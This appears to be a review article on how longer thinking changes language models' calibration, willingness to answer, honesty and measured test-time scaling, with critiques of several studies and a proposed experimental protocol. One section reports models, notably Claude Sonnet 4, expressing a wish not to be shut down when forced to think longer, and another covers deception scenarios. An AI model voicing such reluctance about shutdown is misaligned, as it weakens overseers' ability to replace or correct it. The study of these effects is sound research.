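Thinking for longer may change what a model asserts even when its accuracy stays the same. The model may state more confidence, answer questions it would otherwise have declined, or describe its own preferences differently. Most experiments on these changes vary a provider's thinking budget or effort level, or the instructions in the prompt, without inserting anything into the trace. They therefore measure the effect of longer thinking and can't isolate the effect of an inserted word's meaning, such as that of "Wait".

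### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its stated confidence implies. Researchers use several measures:

- The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy.
- Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign: Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|, where n is the size of a group and N the total.
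- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 right (70%), then gives 50 with 60% confidence and gets 40 right (80%). Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the gap between them is zero, but its calibration error is 20 points because each group is off by 20. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the gap but not in the calibration error, so the calibration error can never be smaller than the gap.

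### Evidence that thinking raises confidence too far

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The panel's scientists label many of these statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and had Gemini guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They scored the labels from 0 to 3 and counted Gemini as overconfident when its average guess was above the scientists' average.

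Gemini was 6% overconfident without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early rise was only 10 statements and could be chance. The fall from 45.0% to 35.7% was 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to chance, although it compares the best budget with the worst. Overconfidence also rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has rated for cancer risk.

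These figures reflect Gemini's guesses about how sure the scientists were, not how sure Gemini was. It could be certain that a statement deserved the label "low". Web search raised its accuracy to 88.3%, which Lacombe and colleagues take as a sign that the model lacked evidence more than reasoning. But in the published reports each label appears right after its statement, so a search could have found the label itself.

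Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model becomes overconfident because its first words commit it to a hypothesis, and each later token is then more likely to agree with it. In their account, this growing agreement raises the model's confidence even if the hypothesis is wrong. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning training, on 47 trick questions. They used four instructions, which ranged from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. In the table, average confidence is the sum of accuracy and the gap.

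| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

Confidence was already near its maximum without reasoning, while accuracy rose by almost 28 points with the heaviest reasoning, which halved the gap between them. The calibration errors in the last column can't be right, because each is smaller than the gap beside it. Only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence level, and a model may be less likely to give a usable reply when it is unsure. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

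### Evidence that thinking improves calibration

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. Each model answered and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They reported that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

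That count probably contains an error, because the main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the third decimal on all six sets. Reasoning models were also better calibrated in other comparisons. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a calibration error of 4.2 points, compared with 12.9 for its ordinary counterpart. Better knowledge can't explain much of this gap, since the two models answered 72.7% and 71.8% of the questions correctly.

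Yoon and colleagues also cut each trace at every tenth of its length and forced the model to give an answer and a confidence level. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on, but ordinary models showed no consistent trend. In one example, a model was asked who set up the Athenian council of 500 and kept the same correct answer, Cleisthenes. Its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when he was ruled out.

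To test which parts of the trace mattered, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the first model's traces. One version removed phrases of doubt or confidence, so that "I'm pretty sure it's a Danish order" became "It is a Danish order." Another kept only the reasoning that led directly to the final answer. The model then answered from the edited trace. The table shows the results on TriviaQA. Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

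| Trace | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases of doubt or confidence | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Only the direct reasoning | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No thinking | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Without the hedging phrases in its trace, the model became overconfident, but its accuracy barely changed. It almost always chose 95% or 65% confidence, though it was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Removing the alternatives and checks worsened all three measures of confidence.

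When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to extend the thinking, calibration did not reliably improve further. They conclude that the quality of the thinking matters more than its quantity.

### Tasks or measures

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. In Hiremath and Hiremath's study, the overconfidence gap narrowed with reasoning, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' result. Only the calibration errors they report suggest that light reasoning made calibration worse, and those values can't be correct.

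Lacombe and colleagues' result still conflicts with Yoon and colleagues', and the difference in tasks is a likely reason. A model that rates its own answer can lower its confidence when it thinks of a rival answer or fails to recall a fact. Lacombe and colleagues instead asked Gemini to rate how well science supports a claim from an authoritative report, and thinking about such a claim may mostly bring up reasons to believe it. The two groups also used different models, so the task may not fully explain the conflict. Testing one model on both tasks at the same thinking budgets would help settle the question.

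### Answering instead of declining

Overconfidence matters more when a model can choose not to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search. They told the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline more than 80% of the questions.

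An automatic grader marked each response as right, wrong or declined. It disagreed with human annotators on 2 of 300 responses. The table covers the models with the clearest changes. It shows how their share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, changed with longer thinking.

| Model | How thinking grew longer | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort level | +25 points |
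| GPT-5 mini | Effort level | More than +15 points |
| o3-mini | Effort level | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | Effort level | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget | More than +5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Effort level | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Inserted "Wait" | More than −12 points |

Accuracy changed much less for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three tests that Zhao and colleagues used.

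The share of wrong answers can rise while accuracy stays level because it is the product of two rates:

share wrong = share answered × share of those answers that are wrong

In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 20 wrong. With longer thinking, it answers 70 and gets 22 right and 48 wrong. A test-time scaling curve would show a gain of 2 points, although the model now makes more than twice as many false claims.

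Zhao and colleagues found that 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. The models that improved did so mostly by declining questions they had previously answered wrongly. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases.

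### Building support for a guess

The traces suggest how longer thinking leads a model to answer. In one, gpt-oss-20b guesses that an artificial intelligence association recognised a researcher "maybe in 2005". It then writes about checking the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it can open, and becomes "fairly sure" of 2005, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which people favour information that supports what they already believe.

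They also report that the final wrong answer first appears proportionally earlier in longer traces. On SimpleQA, its average position moved from 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort to 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, so the model probably wrote about three times as many tokens before first giving the wrong answer. It then had far more text in which to repeat and support that answer.

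Zhao and colleagues explain mathematically why thinking can't supply a missing fact. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of m possibilities, and let I be the information about it that the trained model contains. Thinking only processes what is already in the model and the question, so the final answer can't contain more than I. A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives:

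probability of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For a person's birthday, m is 365. If the model learned nothing about that birthday, I is zero and the bound is 1 − 0.693/5.900, or 88%. The model will then fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks, counting refusals to answer as failures.

Thinking longer can still help when a model has learned a fact but doesn't recall it at once. Moving from minimal to low effort raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4%, and on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, from 14.6% to 64.9%. Raising effort further added little. Longer thinking also helps when the model can get new information. With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times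 as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Some of the increase in wrong answers comes from truncation at the smallest budget. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out before it finished reasoning and then declined to answer, so it gave fewer wrong answers. With 512 tokens, it could finish and sometimes gave a confident wrong answer. Truncation could also affect Lacombe and colleagues' results, since their sharpest changes came at similarly small budgets on the same model.

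Extra computation doesn't always make a model answer more often. When Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 separate responses and took a majority vote, all five models they tested gave fewer wrong answers, in most cases mainly because they declined more often. The rise in wrong answers therefore more likely comes from what happens within one long trace than from the amount of computation.

One study extended the thinking of five open models by inserting "Wait" up to 12 times per question. Accuracy fluctuated without a trend, and only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers. The other four models didn't decline to answer more often, although a word that expresses doubt could have that effect, and Grok-3 mini declined more often without any inserted word.

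### Forced and natural length on the same tasks

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer thinking makes models worse. They used four families:

- Counting with distractions. A model has an apple and an orange, reads some irrelevant probabilities or program code, and must say how many fruits it has.
- Predicting students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress.
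- Logic puzzles in which the model must work out who sits where from a long list of clues.
- Questions related to AI safety, including whether a model objects to shutdown.

One study varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, the prompt named a token budget, included a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model to use all its thinking tokens. In the natural set-up, the prompt didn't mention length. The researchers sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy between ranks.

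The natural and controlled set-ups sometimes gave different results. On the counting task with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest. Gema and colleagues did not see this fall in the controlled set-up. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. On the logic puzzles, longer natural responses were less accurate for all nine models, while controlled budgets gave mixed results, with some models improving.

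The natural set-up avoids telling the model to think longer, but it can't show that length causes errors. Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. However, a model may still write more when it has made a mistake, so the longest of five responses could be the worst even if length did no harm. In the controlled set-up, the researchers choose the budget, which avoids this problem, but telling the model to use every token may itself change how it reasons.

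A third prompt included the same budgets but added that the model didn't need to use all of them. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy on grade prediction and on counting with program code. Either the gentler wording or shorter thinking could explain the difference.

When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without thinking, it relied mostly on study hours, which correlated at 0.73 with actual grades. With more thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible causes but predict grades less well. Giving it examples of students with known grades largely corrected this. Longer thinking did not lower accuracy on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, but in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, repeated "Waits" lowered the GSM8K score of a much smaller model.

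### What models say about being switched off

The safety questions have no correct answer in the usual sense. One states that the model's developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and asks whether it is okay with that. Gema and colleagues used 953 such questions in the controlled set-up and measured the share of responses that expressed no wish to survive.

For Claude Sonnet 4, that share fell from 60% without thinking to 47% with long thinking. It rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having feelings about the matter. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them. With 1,024 tokens, it also expressed a preference for continuing, but in more practical terms.

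Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated, and it presented the preference as a wish to help users. Gema and colleagues chose this task because its trends were clear, while most of the 15 safety tasks showed flat or noisy trends. They conclude that such effects depend on the model and the task, and recommend testing safety at many thinking lengths.

The wording of the prompts is another reason for caution. One prompt told the model to answer directly without thinking, while the other required it to produce thousands of tokens on a question that leaves little to work out. A model that has to write that much may start to introspect and then choose the answer that fits what it has written. The responses are also only questionnaire answers, and a model may act differently when someone actually tries to shut it down.

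### Thinking and honesty

Thinking can also change whether a model chooses to deceive. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models realistic moral choices in which honesty had downsides of varying severity. Reasoning consistently made models of different sizes and from several families more honest, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

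The arguments in the traces don't fully explain this, because the traces often predicted the final choice poorly. Yuan and colleagues found that rephrasing the question, resampling the answer or adding noise to the model's activations changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. They suggest that writing out any deliberation moves the model through different internal states, and that it tends to end in the more stable, honest ones.

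This is compatible with the rise in false answers that Zhao and colleagues found, because a model that reasons its way to a wrong date isn't lying when it gives that date. Thinking could make a model more likely to report what it takes to be true, and also less accurate on questions it can't answer.

### Which results need a matched-length control

Setting only a token budget inserts no words, so results such as Gemini's overconfidence can't come from the meaning of added text. An effort level could have an effect through its wording, because a provider may write it into the prompt, as Anthropic does. In the results below, the wording or content changed along with the length of the reasoning.

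| Result | What changed besides length | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 objects more to shutdown | An order to use every thinking token | The same amount of thinking without the order |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declines more questions | Inserted "Wait" | A neutral string such as "Next" |
| Extension with "Wait," doesn't reliably improve calibration | Inserted "Wait," | A neutral string, since opposite effects could cancel |
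| Reasoning makes models more honest | The content of the reasoning | Filler tokens of the same length |

Yoon and colleagues' removal of hedging phrases comes closest to showing a semantic effect. The edited traces kept the same facts and steps, but they were somewhat shorter, and GPT-4.1 had rewritten them in a style that may have been unfamiliar to the model being tested. Having GPT-4.1 shorten the traces by the same amount while keeping the hedges would control for both length and style.

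## What forced lengths do to measurements of test-time scaling

The same model's test-time scaling curve can rise or fall depending on how researchers set the length of its thinking. A token limit leaves some answers unfinished, an inserted "Wait" adds meaning as well as length, and selecting short natural traces favours reasoning that went smoothly. Readers need to know which method produced a curve to interpret it.

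Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, build this dependence into their definition. For every budget B, the researcher specifies a procedure that answers questions with at most B units of computation. The curve is

G(B) = E[U(the procedure's answer at budget B)]

Here U is an answer's score, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over questions and random choices. The procedure includes the prompt and the stopping rule, so one model has a separate curve for each procedure. The definition allows a curve to stay flat or fall.

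### One model, two slopes

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how steeply accuracy rises with thinking. They ran a model several times at different lengths and averaged the slope over all pairs of runs:

slope = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), for every pair with b > a

Here *f*(*a*) is the model's accuracy when it uses *a* thinking tokens on average. Suppose a model scores 20% at 1,000 tokens, 40% at 2,000 and 50% at 4,000. The three pairs of points have slopes of 20, 5 and 10 percentage points per thousand tokens, which average 11.7.

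The table shows their results on the 2024 AIME problems. They give no unit for the slope, but the values fit percentage points per thousand tokens. Rejection sampling generates traces until one is short enough.

| How they set the length | Runs | Runs within the limit | Slope | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 5 | 100% | +15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 5 | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
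| Token limit in the prompt, enforced by budget forcing | 5 | 100% | +13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 5 | 60% | +3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit in the prompt, enforced by budget forcing | 5 | 100% | +6 | 36.7% |
| Request for short or long thinking | 2 | 50% | +25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 5 | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Budget forcing and rejection sampling used the same model, s1-32B, yet their slopes have opposite signs. The exact values are unreliable because, when two runs differ by only 100 tokens, a single AIME problem changes the slope between them by 33 points per thousand tokens. The steepest slope in the table comes from a single pair of runs, and the method that produced it never exceeded 36.7%, so a steep slope doesn't indicate high accuracy.

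### Why the signs differ

Truncation lowers accuracy at short lengths because it stops the model before it has finished, while rejection sampling raises it by discarding the traces in which the model struggled. s1-32B needed an average of 655 attempts to produce one trace within a 3,500-token limit, and 97 with a limit of 4,000.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that in short traces the model tends to have been on the right track from the start, while long traces contain mistakes and backtracking. Their example is a geometry problem about line segments of length 1 between two axes. In one trace, the model recognised the curve that all the segments touch and correctly answered 23. In another, with 5,923 thinking tokens, it mistook that curve for a circle, noticed that its equations had no valid solution, tried several other approaches and answered 5.

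The same traces can produce both slopes. Suppose that on one question, 60% of a model's traces take a direct route, end within 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 40% take a wrong turn, need 8,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. If the software cuts these longer traces at 4,000 tokens, 10% of them give the right answer.

| Limit | Accuracy with truncation | Accuracy with rejection sampling |
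|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 58% | 90% |
| None | 66% | 66% |

Raising the limit raises the score by 8 points under truncation and lowers it by 24 under rejection sampling, although the model is equally capable in both cases. Neither figure measures how the compute spent on extra thinking affects a finished trace.

Rejection sampling yields an answer to every question at every length limit, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain its falling curve. Those differences do matter when researchers sort natural traces from many questions by length. Models write more on hard questions, so accuracy can fall with length even if thinking helps on every question.

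### Why a cap makes almost any curve rise

A simple argument shows why truncation produces a rising curve. Suppose a model needs a certain number of tokens to reach the right answer on each question it can solve, and any answer it gives earlier is wrong. Its accuracy under a cap is then

accuracy at cap B = share of questions that it can solve within B tokens

This share can't fall when the cap rises. Real curves can break this rule because models sometimes guess correctly, or change a right answer to a wrong one by thinking further. But the general rise requires only that some questions take longer than others.

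Wu confirmed this with four models on AIME 2024. s1 and DeepSeek-V3 had learned from long reasoning traces, while two ordinary Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, had not. Each model's highest cap was a length it rarely exceeded, from 1,024 tokens for the Qwen models to 8,000 for s1. Accuracy fell in all four models as Wu lowered the caps, including the smaller Qwen model, which solved few problems even at its highest cap.

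The Qwen models began to lose right answers when the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they needed. The s1 model could sometimes answer correctly with a third of its original output, because its traces were more repetitive and often reached the answer early.

Wu's stopping method may have steepened some of the curves. The end-of-thinking token was enough to stop s1, but the other models kept reasoning when Wu added a hint at the end of their text. Wu therefore replaced their general instructions with a prompt that began "Give the answer directly without any explanation or reasoning." A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did not follow even this prompt, and Wu excluded the model. More responses received the new prompt at lower caps, so part of the loss may come from its wording.

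Lowering a cap shows how much accuracy a model loses when it can't finish, but it doesn't show that the model could do better than it does at its natural length. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces grew longer and more accurate during reinforcement learning as it began solving problems it had previously failed. Those gains don't isolate the effect of length either, because training also changed the model's weights.

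On s1's AIME curve, only the three rightmost points come from extension, and they account for a gain of just two problems.

### Training under a token limit

A curve can also flatten because of how developers trained the model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually limits the length of each practice answer to save computation, and an answer that hits the limit earns no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a model that is later allowed to think for longer.

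One study trained Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with a training cap of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. It then tested the model on 60 AIME problems with limits of up to 64,000 tokens. Scores for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Limit in the test | Original model | Trained with 4,000-token cap | Trained with 8,000-token cap | Original model's responses that hit the limit |
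|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 17.2% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% | 95% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% | 67% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 33% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 7% |

The model trained with a 4,000-token limit scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both were tested at that limit, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000. It had largely stopped using the extra tokens, since its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens at the highest limit, compared with 27,300 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. Someone who tested both models only at 4,000 tokens would pick the one that does much worse at 64,000.

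The reversal occurred in all 18 training runs, which also covered small Gemma and Nemotron models with training caps of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, those models scored 13 to 25 points lower than the originals. Training on 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles instead of mathematics produced the same pattern.

The drop in score was smaller on tests that need less reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model trained with the 8,000-token cap trailed by 2.2 points at the highest limit and used 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. One of the Nemotron models beat its original by 4 points. All the models are small, and apart from the main AIME comparison, each result comes from a single training run.

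### Scoring unfinished answers as wrong

The original model's low scores at short limits come mainly from a scoring rule. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave no credit for a response that hit the limit, so

score = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

At 32,000 tokens, the original model finished two-thirds of its responses and scored 65.6%, so almost every finished response must have been right. The match is approximate, because at 16,000 tokens the score is higher than the share of responses that finished, so the two columns can't come from exactly the same responses. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the curve mostly measures how many responses the model completed.

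They also generated the responses only once, with the highest limit, and used them to calculate the scores at lower limits. A response counted as correct at a given limit if its answer was right and it had finished within that limit. Under this rule, a score can't fall as the limit rises, so the curve can't reveal harmful overthinking.

The table shows how much the original model's scores depend on whether it is forced to answer at the token limit, for the same total number of tokens. The last column shows scores for the model trained with the 4,000-token cap, at a slightly lower limit of 4,096 tokens.

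| Test | Total tokens | Original, unfinished counted as wrong | Original, forced to answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 4,216 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,112 | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5,120 | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

Forcing an answer on unfinished responses added 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. The questions have four options, so blind guesses would have added about 24 points. The remaining 32 must come from work the model had already done in its trace. On AIME, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, forcing an answer added 8.9 points.

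The trained model's lead on GPQA Diamond therefore shrinks from 63 points to 7 when the original model can answer in time. On AIME the lead is still more than 26 points, so training improved what the model could do with a short trace. The scoring rule can't explain why the trained model scores lower than the original at 64,000 tokens, because few of the original model's responses were unfinished at that length.

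*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) found a smaller loss that a token limit had hidden. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B to think more briefly, mainly by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct responses. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the trained and original models solved about the same number of 1,276 hard problems. Lorup then let every trace that had hit the limit continue, up to 80,000 tokens. The original solved 32 more problems and the trained model 11 more, which left the trained model 25 behind in total (95% interval 1 to 49). Because each longer trace contains the shorter one, this comparison avoids the selection that distorts rejection sampling.

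### Whether "Wait" restores the lost scaling

If training had only taught the model to stop early, making it continue might recover the original model's accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained with the 4,000-token cap. They removed its final answer, reopened the thinking, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy didn't change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

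In one example, the model had correctly found that the product of two unknowns is 25. After the inserted "Waits", it repeated the same calculation and wrote that it had already checked the work twice.

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA Diamond. The scoring rule is again the likely reason, because the additional text pushed responses past the limit before they reached an answer.

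Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that training shortened the reasoning itself instead of just moving the stopping point. The experiment supports this only weakly. The "Waits" added about 2,600 tokens to AIME responses that averaged 5,000, so the extended responses were still far shorter than the original model's 27,300. They also didn't test a neutral string for comparison, so the doubt expressed by "Wait" could have cancelled a gain from the extra tokens.

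Stating a limit in the prompt didn't control length well either. Telling the original model that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens shortened its average response only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%.

### Unfinished answers in training

The treatment of unfinished answers also affects what a model learns. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in several other ways and compared each version with the original model. The reinforcement-learning versions were all trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens.

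| Training method | Change at 8,000 tokens | Change at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for unfinished answers | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Added penalty for length near the cap | +35.0 points | −28.8 points |
| Unfinished answers ignored | +29.2 points | −19.1 points |
| Unfinished answers forced, then rewarded if right | −2.2 points | −1.6 points |
| No reward for unfinished answers, easier questions | +11.6 points | −6.8 points |
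| Fine-tuning on traces that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | −1.4 points | +4.3 points |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4,000 tokens with a right forced answer | +9.3 points | −38.4 points |

Individual scores have margins of error of up to about 11 points, so the changes of only a few points could be chance. The larger changes show a trade-off, since the methods that raised scores most at 8,000 tokens also caused much of the loss at 64,000. Rewarding forced answers removed nearly all of that loss, but also the gain at 8,000.

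The two fine-tuning rows give the clearest contrast. Both sets of traces had at most about 4,000 tokens of thinking, but the model trained on naturally short traces scored 83.0% at the highest limit, while the model trained on truncated ones scored 40.4%. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute the gap to the artificial endings. However, they took the truncated traces from responses that would have run longer, probably to harder problems, so the two sets may differ in more than their endings.

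A flat or falling curve is therefore weak evidence that further thinking is useless in general. It may only reflect the length of the answers the model was trained on.

### Do natural and forced long traces decline alike?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the forcing itself did not cause the accuracy losses they found under budget forcing. They compared forced traces from their 32-billion-parameter model with traces that reached the same length naturally.

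| Thinking tokens | Natural traces | Forced traces |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The values in the columns are close, but forcing can bring every question to the same length, whereas the natural traces in each row come from different questions. Of the natural traces longer than 8,000 tokens, 78% came from harder problems.

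The forced column also conflicts with the accuracies reported elsewhere in the study. On AIME, forced accuracy was 53.8% at 8,000 tokens, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000, a slight overall rise. In the comparison above, it fell by more than 5 points over the same range. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which questions the forced traces cover.

The natural results also look too low. They imply that the model answered about 309 of 560 questions correctly, or 55%. But 500 of those questions came from MATH500, on which Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 94.3% for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That score is about 470 correct answers on MATH500 alone.

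The flip counts have more serious problems. They imply a net loss of 55 right answers after 12,000 tokens, but the model had only about 33 right answers at that point. The counts also contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues describe each one as the total from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the count from 1,000 tokens should include all the later flips. But it includes only 31 harmful flips, while the count from 12,000 includes 79. The count from 16,000 should be zero, but it is 83.

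The full text doesn't reconcile these figures. The study therefore can't show whether natural and forced traces decline alike, and neither its flip counts nor this comparison should count as evidence.

### A worked protocol

A better experiment would extend the same traces in several ways. The following design tests whether 1,000 more thinking tokens improve a model's answers and whether "Wait" changes that effect. It requires a model with public weights.

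1. Collect 2,000 questions that don't offer answer options. Generate one trace for each, with a limit so high that almost none reach it, and save each trace up to the point where the model tries to stop.
2. Continue every saved trace under five conditions. In one, let the model stop. In the other four, block the stop and append "Wait,", "Next,", "Okay," or nothing.
3. In the four extended conditions, keep the thinking open until the model has written 1,000 more tokens. If it tries to stop sooner, block the attempt without adding any text, so that each trace contains at most one inserted string.
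4. End the thinking in the same way under all five conditions, with the end-of-thinking token and an open answer box. Set the same small limit on the answer, so that the model can't continue its reasoning there.
5. Run the "Next," condition a second time with different random choices.

"Next," is the main neutral string because Kou and colleagues found that inserting it led to about as much revision as inserting nothing. Testing "Okay," as well shows whether the result depends on that choice. Repeating the "Next," run shows how many answers differ by chance alone. Researchers should also count the traces that loop under each condition.

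Saving the traces keeps everything before the intervention identical. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) compared stopping rules this way, using one fixed set of traces and one way of counting tokens. In a Gemma comparison by Zavidnyi and colleagues that lacked this control, forcing answers at about 4,000 tokens appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 3 points, although almost no ordinary response reached that limit. Responses averaged 2,880 tokens in the forced run and 1,640 in the ordinary run, so the two runs must have differed in more than the forced answers.

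### How many questions it takes

Using the same traces also reduces the number of questions needed, because only questions on which two conditions disagree affect the comparison. Let q be the share of such questions and d the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is roughly

N = 7.84 × q / d²

If the conditions disagree on 10% of questions and differ by 2 points in accuracy, the experiment needs N = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004 = 1,960 questions. With separate questions for each condition and an accuracy of about 60%, it would need around 9,400 per condition. If both conditions used the same 30 problems from one AIME exam, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points.

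The table shows invented results for 2,000 questions. Flips are relative to stopping naturally.

| Condition | Right answers | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural stop | 1,200 (60.0%) | – | – |
| "Next," and 1,000 tokens | 1,240 (62.0%) | 100 | 60 |
| "Wait," and 1,000 tokens | 1,190 (59.5%) | 120 | 130 |

The compute effect is +2.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.2). Suppose 140 questions are right only after "Next," and 90 only after "Wait,". The semantic effect is then −2.5 points (−4.0 to −1.0). The total effect of "Wait," is −0.5 points (−2.0 to 1.0), so an experiment without "Next," would have detected no effect. The flips show that "Wait," lost more than twice as many right answers as "Next," did, while correcting only slightly more wrong ones.

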